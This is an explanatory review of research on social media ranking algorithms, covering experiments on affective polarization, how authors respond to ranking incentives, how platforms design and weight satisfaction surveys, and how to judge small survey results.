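Across all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, because they felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the effect equals two and a half years of growth. They found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, news knowledge or well-being.

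The evidence for the main result is moderate. It was significant at the 5% level, but the researchers had named ten primary outcomes. If none of the ten had really changed and they were unrelated to each other, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one such result. However, the estimates for all five methods were in the same direction, and two earlier experiments, by Piccardi and colleagues and by Levy (2021), found reductions of similar size. Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, which reduced the gap by about one point.

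The final sample is also smaller than the headline number, with 3,739 responses to the last survey. The researchers excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week, which could have biased the results if one ranking had led more people to remove it. They found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others.

Time on the platforms changed very little. People with the new rankings spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarization, but it worsened reported experiences by 0.068 SD. Users' survey ratings would therefore have been higher for the normal feed than for the one estimated to reduce hostility most.

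*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's post announcing the results, describes the effects of changing an algorithm as permanent and potentially compounding. The experiment supports the weaker claim that an effect can be present after several months of continuous use. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasts once the normal ranking returns, and a compounding effect would have to keep growing.

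### A miniature platform

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) built a small feed that they could control completely. They published the full study as *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026). About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts covering six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. About 1,000 other people then stated their beliefs before and after reading three posts on each topic.

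The researchers chose the three posts in one of five ways:

- at random
- by total votes, whether up or down
- by upvotes from the reader's own political side, which they called personalised engagement
- by how evenly liberals and conservatives had upvoted them, called bridging
- by how much the other side had upvoted them and the reader's own side had passed over them, called intelligence-based ranking

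People with the personalised feed gave the posts they saw more upvotes and rated them as more insightful than any other group did. They also ended up agreeing less on the opinion topics and making less accurate predictions. If both findings are right, the feed people liked most was also the one that left them least well informed.

The finding about ratings is stronger than the one about agreement and accuracy. To measure agreement and accuracy, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 from the roughly 200 people who had each kind of feed, then compared the groups. Group averages vary much less than individuals do, so a small difference between people can look large compared with the variation between groups. For example, the intelligence-based feed improved individual accuracy more than the personalised feed did, by 0.82 SD of the group averages but only about 0.06 SD of the variation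 between individuals. With 200 people per feed, chance alone would produce a gap of that size on a single topic more than half the time. Effects may be clearer on some topics, but the averages don't establish a general effect.

Most of the rules also showed the same three posts on a topic to everyone, or to everyone on one political side, so a feed could do well because its three posts happened to argue for the right answer. This may be why feeds that should have helped sometimes did not. Bridging produced more agreement than the personalised feed in 65% of comparisons between groups, but more than the random feed in only 35%. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that intelligence-based ranking beat engagement-based ranking on accuracy. In the 2024 results, it beat only the personalised kind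 of engagement-based ranking. Ranking by total votes did better than intelligence-based ranking in most comparisons, although readers found its posts the least civil.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen says the team deliberately used highly simplified algorithms. The personalised feed had only two versions, one for liberals and one for conservatives, and did not learn from anyone's behaviour.

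### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed instead of a personalised one | 3 months | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | No effect of 0.12 SD or more |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or balanced recommendations | One session | No detectable polarization |
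| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Personalised feed instead of a chronological one | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Chronological feed instead of a personalised one | 7 weeks | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved up or down | 10 days | Polarization changed by about 2 points |
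| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 6 months | Polarization down 0.027 SD, or 1.5 points |

Some of these results conflict less than they appear to. In their Facebook experiment, Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more, while Stray and colleagues found one of 0.027 SD. If reducing like-minded posts had also lowered polarization by 0.027 SD, the Facebook experiment would probably have missed it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the difference most likely arose because the 2020 experiments tested different algorithms. That may be so, but the figures are also consistent with both interventions having had the same effect.

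The direction of the switch may explain another apparent conflict. Guess and colleagues took people off the personalised feed and found no change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same, but they did find an effect when they switched the algorithm on, which neither 2020 experiment tested. The 2020 results show that a few months without the algorithm did little to change people's attitudes, but they don't rule out an effect from the years people had already spent with it.

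The platforms also differ in how political their content is. Politics made up about 7% of the median Facebook feed in 2020 but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by 17.5 percentage points, which was a large change to the feed as a whole. But if 7% of that content was political, they removed only about one like-minded political post from every hundred posts in the feed. The changes Stray and colleagues made were also limited, because they could alter feeds only on desktop computers and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

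Longer experiments do not always find larger effects. Piccardi and colleagues found a slightly larger effect in ten days than Stray and colleagues found in six months. This may be because a strong change to the feed works quickly or because part of an early effect wears off, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only affective polarization, they would have reported no effect in either direction. Feelings about the parties tend to be stable, whereas many people may not have had firm views in 2023 about a new criminal investigation. An experiment that finds no effect on affective polarization therefore doesn't rule out a change in opinions, since opinions can change without people becoming more hostile.

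Finally, making a feed less one-sided is different from making it less hostile. The experiments that changed how many posts came from each side mostly found no effect, while Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of hostility and found one. Other results leave it unclear whether hostile posts do the damage and one-sided feeds are harmless. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment also reduced uncivil language, without a measurable effect on attitudes. Add News, which added varied sources, worked about as well as the method that pushed down toxic posts. Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish their ranking methods from each other. To settle the question, an experiment would have to vary hostility and one-sidedness independently, for example by giving some people hostile posts from both sides and others civil posts from one side.

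### Effects on what people post

The field experiments changed individual users' feeds but left the rest of the platform unchanged. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that this misses a second effect, in which people learn which messages the ranking spreads and adjust what they post, gradually changing the supply of posts available to everyone.

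Suppose engagement-based ranking has encouraged people to write hostile posts, so that these make up 20% of the posts on a platform instead of 10%. The ranking also raises their share of a personalised feed to 30%. An experimenter who moves some users to a chronological feed will find that 20% of the posts they see are hostile, and will conclude that ranking adds ten percentage points. But if the platform had never used engagement-based ranking, the figure would be 10%, so the full effect is twenty points. The experiment misses half of it because both groups were reading posts by people who were still competing for engagement.

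Because of this, feeds could have small effects on individual readers but a large effect on public debate, though the evidence for the large effect is mixed. On the blog *Never Met a Science*, Munger discusses the 2020 studies and suggests that the largest effect of social media by far is the audience's influence on people who post. Stalinski and colleagues, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found that hiding toxic posts from users for six weeks made the users' own posts less toxic. What people read can therefore affect what they write, although Clementson describes a slightly different effect, in which people write whatever earns them an audience.

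*Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed over 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 US elections, and found less evidence than might be expected that engagement steers candidates towards divisive subjects. Tweets on these subjects, such as guns and abortion, got much more engagement than tweets on the issues voters cared about most, such as the economy and health care. Yet candidates mostly tweeted about voters' priorities, and those who gained the most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. The need to win elections may restrain candidates in a way that doesn't apply to someone who lives off advertising revenue. The study also examined only the choice of subject, so candidates could still have learned to write more angrily about subjects like health care.

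Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a whole platform adopted them, partly because journalists and politicians would have a reason to post more constructively. That is possible, but people who post also learn to exploit a ranking. If a classifier scores posts higher for compassion and personal stories, some people will add a touching anecdote to an attack they would have posted anyway.

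### A design that could test it

To detect a change in the supply of posts, researchers would have to assign whole communities to different rankings and record what their members write. The communities could be language groups, local groups or Reddit forums. Most of the people who read a community's posts would have to belong to it, because an author has little reason to write differently if only 5% of their audience is in the experiment.

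A more informative version would also vary how many people in each community get the new ranking. For example, nobody might get it in some communities, while 80% of people get it in others. The researchers could then compare people who kept the old ranking in both kinds of community. Their feeds would be ranked in the same way, so if those in the 80% communities saw fewer hostile posts, the supply of such posts must have changed. Comparing people with the old and new rankings within the same community would give the direct effect of ranking on readers, as in the existing experiments.

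This design needs many more participants, because people in the same community resemble each other and react to the same events. If communities have 100 members each and the correlation between members' outcomes is 0.02, then 10,000 people provide about as much information as 3,400 people assigned individually. The experiment would also have to run long enough for authors to notice what now succeeds, and for some to give up or move elsewhere.

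A cheaper experiment would randomise the reward instead. Researchers could give some authors' constructive posts extra reach and see whether those authors write more of them. This would test whether authors respond to incentives, but not how much the total supply of constructive posts would change once all authors were competing under the new rule.

Browser extensions can't do either, because they change only what their own users see. A platform could, and outsiders may be able to on open networks. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent researchers can alter parts of a live network such as Bluesky, including its recommendation systems and moderation services. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are already building an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps. For a test of supply, enough of a community's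 readers would have to use the experimental feed for the people who post in that community to notice the difference.

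## What satisfaction questions measure

In the experiments by Stray and colleagues and by Burton and colleagues, users did not give higher ratings to the feeds that did best on other measures. How much such ratings should count depends on what people were asked. "Are you satisfied?" can refer to one video, an evening's scrolling or a whole platform, and the same person might reasonably answer differently for each.

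### One post, one session or the whole platform

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where staff from seven platforms exchanged information with academics. It separates item-level surveys, which are about one post or video, from user-level surveys, which are about a session or the whole platform. Platform staff have also published the exact wording of survey questions, for Meta in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) and for the video app Kuaishou in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026).

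| What the question covers | Wording or subject | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| One video | "Was this video worth your time?" | Meta |
| One video | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Meta |
| One video | "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Kuaishou |
| One session | "Rate your YouTube experience today" | YouTube |
| One session | Problems the user had on her YouTube homepage today | YouTube |
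| The platform | Whether Facebook "cares about you" | Facebook |

A user can rate every post in a session highly and still be dissatisfied with the session. If her feed shows 20 posts about one news story, she may find each worth her time as she reads it, yet close the app wishing she had seen something else. YouTube's wording is the only one in the table that mentions variety. Its list of homepage problems includes "too few videos from new topics/channels".

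Answers to questions about a whole platform barely change when its ranking changes. In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions", one of the largest changes it has made. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If 40% of users had given that answer before, 40.2% would have given it afterwards, and an experiment would need almost a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So even if many users notice a new ranking, a company will probably find no change in satisfaction with the platform. Ranking changes have clearer effects on answers to narrower questions, such as whether someone has seen nudity in the past week.

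### Wording and answer scales

Small changes in wording can change users' answers. Several people at the workshop had found that answers differed significantly between whether a post makes the user angry and whether it would make people angry, and between whether the user likes a post and whether it is good for the world. Both answers in each pair can be honest. For example, someone can enjoy celebrity gossip and think the world would be better off without it.

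The answer scale matters as much. Workshop participants said it is hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Most videos meet the low bar of being "worth your time". YouTube has dealt with this by offering five options, four of them favourable: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

Suppose that 90 out of 100 viewers would give either of two videos a 4 or a 5 on an ordinary scale. On YouTube's scale, 60 of them might rate the first video "good" and 30 might rate it higher, while 20 might rate the second "good" and 70 might rate it higher. YouTube's scale would then show that viewers like the second video much more, a difference the ordinary scale would miss. But YouTube's scale loses detail at the low end, where a dull video and an upsetting one both count as "not good".

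The same answers can produce different satisfaction rates. Suppose 100 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with 30 fives, 30 fours, 20 threes, 10 twos and 10 ones.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 3.6 out of 5 |
| Share answering 4 or 5 | 60% |
| Share answering 4 or 5, leaving out the threes | 75% |
| Share answering 3 or more | 80% |

Bakhshi and colleagues left out answers of three when they trained a model on survey answers, because including them made the model's predictions worse. That is reasonable for training, but a company that left them out when reporting its satisfaction rate would make its feed look better than it is.

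Platforms also differ in when they ask about satisfaction. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched at least seven seconds of a video or half of it, so that the answer is based on actual viewing. Meta's surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped. If a user skips 40 of 100 videos within a few seconds because she dislikes them, watches the other 60 and is satisfied with 45, her satisfaction rate would be 75% under Kuaishou's method and 45% under Meta's.

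### From a few answers to a ranking signal

No platform can ask about every post. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers. To use these answers in ranking, a platform has to estimate how users would have answered for all the other views.

A satisfaction survey starts by choosing at random which post views to ask about. Likes and comments come disproportionately from a small group of very active users, and people can organise to inflate them. A random sample of views avoids both problems, but the answers may still be skewed because people choose whether to respond.

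The platform then corrects for differences in who answers. Suppose heavy and light users each account for half of all views, but heavy users answer 4% of the surveys they see and light users answer 1%. Heavy users are satisfied with 80% of videos and light users with 50%. Because heavy users supply four-fifths of the answers, the raw satisfaction rate is 74%. Counting each light user's answer four times as much lowers the rate to the correct figure of 65%. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted answers this way by age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. But weights can correct only for differences the platform has recorded. If bored light users ignore the survey and contented ones answer it, the result will be too favourable even after weighting.

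Next, a model learns to predict the survey answers from what the platform knows about each user and video. Much of that information is about engagement, including existing predictions of whether the user will like, share or finish the video, so a survey-based signal still partly reflects behaviour. If most people who finish a video say they are satisfied, the model will tend to treat finishing as a sign of satisfaction, even for a user who regularly watches to the end and regrets it. Her own view is included only if she receives a survey.

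The predictions are also weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Such predictions can still improve a feed on average, because small gains add up over billions of views, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular user will like a particular video.

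Finally, the prediction enters the score. In Bakhshi and colleagues' version, *p* is the predicted chance of a favourable answer, and

final score = usual score + boost − demotion

Any video with *p* above 0.76 gets the same fixed boost. A video with *p* below 0.38 gets a demotion equal to a constant times (0.38 − *p*), so the demotion grows as *p* falls. Videos in between keep their usual score. If the boost is 0.1 and the constant is 0.5, a video with *p* = 0.8 gains 0.1, one with *p* = 0.18 loses 0.1, and one with *p* = 0.6 keeps the same score.

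Meta set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the videos above it would get a favourable answer. The lower threshold was less strict: 60% of the videos below it would get an unfavourable answer, so users would not have given a bad rating to about two in five of the videos the system demoted.

### Meta's interest survey for Reels

In January 2026, Meta described a system of this kind for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. In the User True Interest Survey, Meta picks viewing sessions at random each day and asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. It reduces the ratings to match or no match, and trains a small model to predict the result from the main ranking model's predictions.

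Meta compared the model with its earlier rule for guessing people's interests. Precision, the share of videos labelled a match that users agreed were one, rose from 48.3% with the rule to 63.2% with the model. Recall, the share of true matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all videos it labelled correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

These three figures are consistent only if users called about 39% of the videos a match, so we can work out what happened to a typical 1,000 videos.

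| Out of 1,000 videos | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a match | 369 | 411 |
| Labelled a match, and users agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Labelled a match, but users disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| True matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rule was wrong about more than half of the videos it picked out as matches. Labelling every video "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule was. This is evidence that a platform can have a detailed record of someone's behaviour and still misjudge what interests them. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches still aren't. The share of videos that were matches, about 39%, depends on where Meta drew the line on the five-point scale, so it doesn't show that people dislike most of what they see on Reels.

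In a test with more than 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. Meta had trained the model to predict answers to that kind of question, so some improvement in the ratings was to be expected. The rise in engagement is more informative because it shows that a platform can follow people's answers without losing their attention.

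Meta also reports that the system showed more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. That probably makes users' feeds less alike, but it could make each feed narrower. In the earlier football and cooking example, a fan whose feed had become 97% football might well say that nearly every video matched her interests. Meta lists improving the diversity of recommendations among its future work.

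### Asking users whether they will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared this question with the ones about interests and time well spent, collecting between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025.

The three questions overlap, but they are not interchangeable measures of a single quantity called satisfaction. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the user's time, and 0.58 with answers about interests. They were closer to the answers about time for videos about learning or DIY, and to the answers about interests for videos about celebrities, technology or fashion.

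The researchers then tried to predict whether each user would return the next day. A model that used past behaviour and other information was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference. They conclude that the new question is the best predictor of the three.

A question about returning ought to predict return visits well, but that doesn't make it a better measure of satisfaction. Someone who regrets the hour she spends on an app every night can truthfully say she is very likely to return tomorrow. If a platform tests several questions and keeps the one that best predicts retention, it may end up measuring habit. The "worth your time" question predicted retention less well, but it may better identify users who return to something they don't value.

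When Meta used the predictions in ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about one extra session for every 3,300. "Not interested" clicks fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.36%. The fall in complaints is better evidence that users' experience improved. The researchers write that such methods can resolve the trade-off between growth and responsibility, but acknowledge that a two-week test can't show the longer-term effects on users.

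### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison by outside researchers between engagement and users' own wishes. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users who followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, covering the screen so that nobody saw them before rating them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

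| Outcome | Engagement-based timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
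| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was larger, at 0.75 SD. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses in advance, and labels from a language model gave broadly the same results as readers' own judgements. The effects on readers' views of each side are less comparable with those in the experiments described earlier, because participants said how they felt immediately after reading each tweet. The −0.17 SD effect is therefore a momentary reaction and may not last until the next day.

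Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political choices less than the political tweets in their chronological timelines. A question about the whole timeline would have shown only the mild approval. The −0.18 compares these two sets of political tweets, so it doesn't show that people wanted fewer political tweets than other kinds, although Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the study implies this.

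Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from what users said they wanted. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this timeline were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based timeline, and they made readers happier.

But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The timeline was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and it did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more of an echo chamber.

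This part of the study was exploratory, and the result depends on the method. Users had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. If someone said yes to 14 out of 20, the tie-breaking rule decided which four to drop. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, the timeline contained far less hostility to the other side and no more content from the reader's own side than the other timelines. The pool was also tiny, and the engagement-based ranking had picked about half of it. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

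The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge every tweet, including many they would normally scroll past. The study covers Twitter's ranking before the changes described earlier, so it can't show what X's users would say about their feeds now.

### Young adults as feed designers

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about stated preferences. They asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to choose one of three imaginary people (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and rank posts from a set of 15 for that person's news feed. The researchers then showed participants the same posts ranked by the total engagement they had received on Facebook.

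The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and contained about as much cross-cutting content as the engagement-based feed. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying. Kim and colleagues suggest that ranking by stated preferences does not necessarily lead to echo chambers, which seems to contradict the Twitter study.

However, Twitter users said what they wanted to see themselves, while these participants told an interviewer what someone else ought to see. People may well recommend a balance of news that they would not choose for themselves. The researchers chose this task to get judgements about how a feed should work without the embarrassment of discussing participants' own habits. The study is therefore useful for learning what young adults think a good feed is, but it is weak evidence of what they would enjoy. The participants were also comparing something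 they had just made with a ranking that ignored the imaginary person's interests.

The study also can't show how common a gap between wishes and behaviour is, because the researchers excluded four people who did not have one. Their test for a gap was easy to meet. Participants had a minute to react to eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar ones according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Anyone who reacted to a low-quality post and gave that type of post one coin or none counted as having a gap. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts leave most posts with one coin each, so a person with no strong preferences could qualify by liking a single low-quality post. Some of the gap may also arise because participants could like as many posts as they wanted but had only ten coins to divide.

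### Opinion polls and behaviour

Poll questions about feed preferences are even more abstract. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

Two earlier YouGov polls of Americans show how much the format of a question can affect the answers. In March 2023, people rated each option separately, and 76% called chronological order a good idea while 48% said the same of algorithmic order. The total is 124%, so at least 24% approved of both. In January 2025, people had to choose one way of displaying posts on their "ideal social media platform". According to *Social Media and Free Speech* (2025), 51% chose chronological, 24% algorithmic and 4% a feed selected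 by editors, while 22% were not sure. A critic could cite the second poll as evidence that only a quarter of Americans want an algorithm, while a platform could cite the first as evidence that about half think one is a good idea.

The word "algorithm" may also affect people's answers. In the 2023 poll, 66% thought it was good for platforms to offer "personalized recommendations", while 48% approved of ordering posts algorithmically. But the two features differ somewhat, since someone can want recommendations in a separate section and a main feed in chronological order.

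Heavy users' preference for algorithmic feeds has several possible explanations. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an article about recent YouGov data, suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. Liking the algorithm could equally lead people to spend more time on social media. Age probably explains part of the pattern. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16% of older adults. In the younger group, 43% spent at least five hours a day on social media, compared with 13% of the older group. To find out whether use changes the preference, YouGov would have to follow the same people over time.

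People's behaviour looks quite different from what they tell pollsters. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological timeline from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to a 2022 analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In the 2020 experiments, moving people to a chronological feed cut the time they spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithm when they had the choice.

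Low opt-out rates are weak evidence that people want the algorithm, because most people never change a default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hid the number of likes when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. Neither figure measures how many people wanted the setting. Similarly, if 5% of users switch to a chronological feed and 46% tell a pollster they prefer one, the share who would choose it with no default could be anywhere in between.

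### Two readings of the gap

One explanation for the gap is that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. People click on impulse and argue with posts they object to, and Epstein and colleagues give this as the reason X's ranking doesn't match its users' values. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

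Two platform experiments support a version of this. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality rules from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. In both cases, the early change in engagement was the opposite of the later one. But the platforms acted on quality scores, not users' answers, so the results don't show that surveys would have predicted the later change.

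When people's survey answers conflict with how they use a feed, the answers may be misleading. Respondents don't have to act on what they say, and they may describe the reader they would like to be. Someone who hasn't used a chronological feed for years can tell a pollster she prefers one, then try it, find it dull and use it less. Her reduced use would be a better guide to her preference than her answer, unless she spends less time there because she quickly finds what she came for.

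The Twitter study does not fit easily into either reading. If people were mainly trying to make a good impression, they should have said they wanted to hear from the other side, but they tended to reject its tweets. Their answers seem sincere, but acting on them might still make their feeds more one-sided. However, stated preferences do not always favour a person's own group more than engagement does. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by engagement increased exposure to people of the user's own race or religion, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Milli's team suggests that people may favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse, which would explain why the pattern is different for politics.

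Asking people to choose a feed after trying both would give better evidence of their preference than an opinion poll or a count of clicks. Researchers could give people several weeks on each feed, in random order, then have them choose one for the next few months, with neither as the default. People would know what they were choosing and would have to use the feed they chose. Their choice would show which feed they preferred, though they could still prefer the narrower one.

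## How to read a small satisfaction survey

Most surveys about personalised feeds are much smaller than the ones platforms run. A student or journalist may have a hundred answers, no access to the platform's records and no control over the feed. A survey like that can be useful, but people often cite it for claims it can't support.

Suppose a researcher emails 1,000 users of a video app and asks, "Overall, are you satisfied with your feed?" One hundred people answer, and 72 say yes. A news report concludes that 72% of users are happy with the algorithm and that fears of a filter bubble are therefore overblown. A reader can check that conclusion by asking six questions in order:

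1. Whom did the researcher invite?
2. Who answered?
3. What did the questions ask?
4. What is the comparison?
5. How many people answered?
6. Which claim can the answers carry?

A large sample doesn't help much if the answer to one of the first four questions is bad, though people tend to start with the fifth.

### Whom the researcher invited

The 1,000 addresses represent last month's users if the app picked them at random from everyone who used it that month, but they represent people who join fan groups if the researcher found them in one.

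Neither list includes people who have left the app. Suppose a fifth of those who joined a year ago left because they disliked the feed. If 72% of those who remain are satisfied, they make up only 58% of everyone who joined. An app's satisfaction rate can even rise because its unhappiest users have left.

Academic surveys often use convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to reach, or snowball samples, in which participants pass the questionnaire on to people they know. Friends tend to be alike, so their answers partly repeat each other. If 100 respondents were ten groups of ten friends, and answers within each group had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 36 people chosen independently. Sharing the link on social media creates another problem for a study of filter bubbles, because personalised feeds then affect who sees the survey.

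### Who answered

The usual 95% interval for 72 out of 100 runs from about 62% to 80%. It allows for chance, as if the researcher had picked the 100 respondents at random from the 1,000. But the respondents chose to answer, and the other 900 people did not. If the two groups differ, the result has an error called nonresponse bias.

If none of the 900 people who did not answer are satisfied, the true share among everyone invited is 72 out of 1,000, or 7%. If all of them are, it is 972 out of 1,000, or 97%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule out anything in between. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who did not answer.

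The size of the error depends on two things:

error = share who did not answer × (satisfaction of those who answered − satisfaction of those who did not)

If half of the 900 people who did not respond are satisfied, the error is 0.9 × (72 − 50), or about 20 percentage points, and the true figure is 52%. Most of the people invited would be dissatisfied only if satisfaction among the 900 were below about 48%. That may or may not be plausible, because fans of the app may be glad to answer a survey, but people with a complaint may be even keener. A low response rate can therefore bias the result in either direction.

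Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't solve this. If the researcher invited another 5,000 people and got 500 more answers, the interval would narrow to roughly 68% to 76%, but it might still be centred on the wrong number. The researcher would do better to pick 60 of the 900 at random and follow up with phone calls and an offer of payment. If 50 of them answered and 25 were satisfied, that would be good evidence that the true figure is well below 72%.

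### What the questions asked

Platform staff have found that small changes in wording can change the answers. The news report's more basic problem is that it draws a conclusion about variety from a question that doesn't mention variety.

Suppose the researcher had also asked whether "my feed shows me a wide range of content", and 65 people had agreed. Their answers would measure how varied the feed seemed to them, not how varied it was, because people recall poorly what they have been shown. Users also cannot see what the feed left out, and many have little idea how it selects posts. Meyer (2018), in *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress*, reported a Pew survey in which 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand well why certain posts appeared in their feed.

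People also judge variety by different standards. One user may call a feed varied because it covers six football clubs, while another may find the same feed monotonous. If the app replaced ten football creators with thirty, perceived variety might rise even though the mix of topics stayed the same. Perceived variety is still worth measuring, since someone who finds her feed repetitive may leave even if the logs show a varied mix of topics.

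### What the comparison is

To interpret a satisfaction rate of 72%, we need to know what share of the same people would be satisfied with a chronological feed. Personalisation has lowered satisfaction if that share is 80% and raised it if it is only 50%.

To answer this, the researcher would need to assign feeds at random, because people who seek out a chronological feed may be harder to please. Suppose she had done this for a month with the 100 respondents, 50 on each feed, and found that 36 were satisfied with the personalised feed and 33 with the chronological one. The personalised feed is ahead by six percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 12 points behind to 24 points ahead.

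### How many people answered

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two groups of equal size, and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference that a study can detect with 80% power is

smallest difference in SD = 2.8 × √(2 / people per group)

The last column of the table converts this into percentage points for a satisfaction rate of about 72%.

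| People per group | Smallest difference reliably detected | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 SD | 25 |
| 200 | 0.28 SD | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 SD | 6 |
| 6,300 | 0.05 SD | 2 |
| 50,000 | 0.018 SD | 0.8 |

The row for 0.05 SD matters because Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes, such as well-being and polarization, by less than 0.05 SD within six months. If 10% of people respond, a researcher would have to invite about 126,000 people to get two groups of 6,300.

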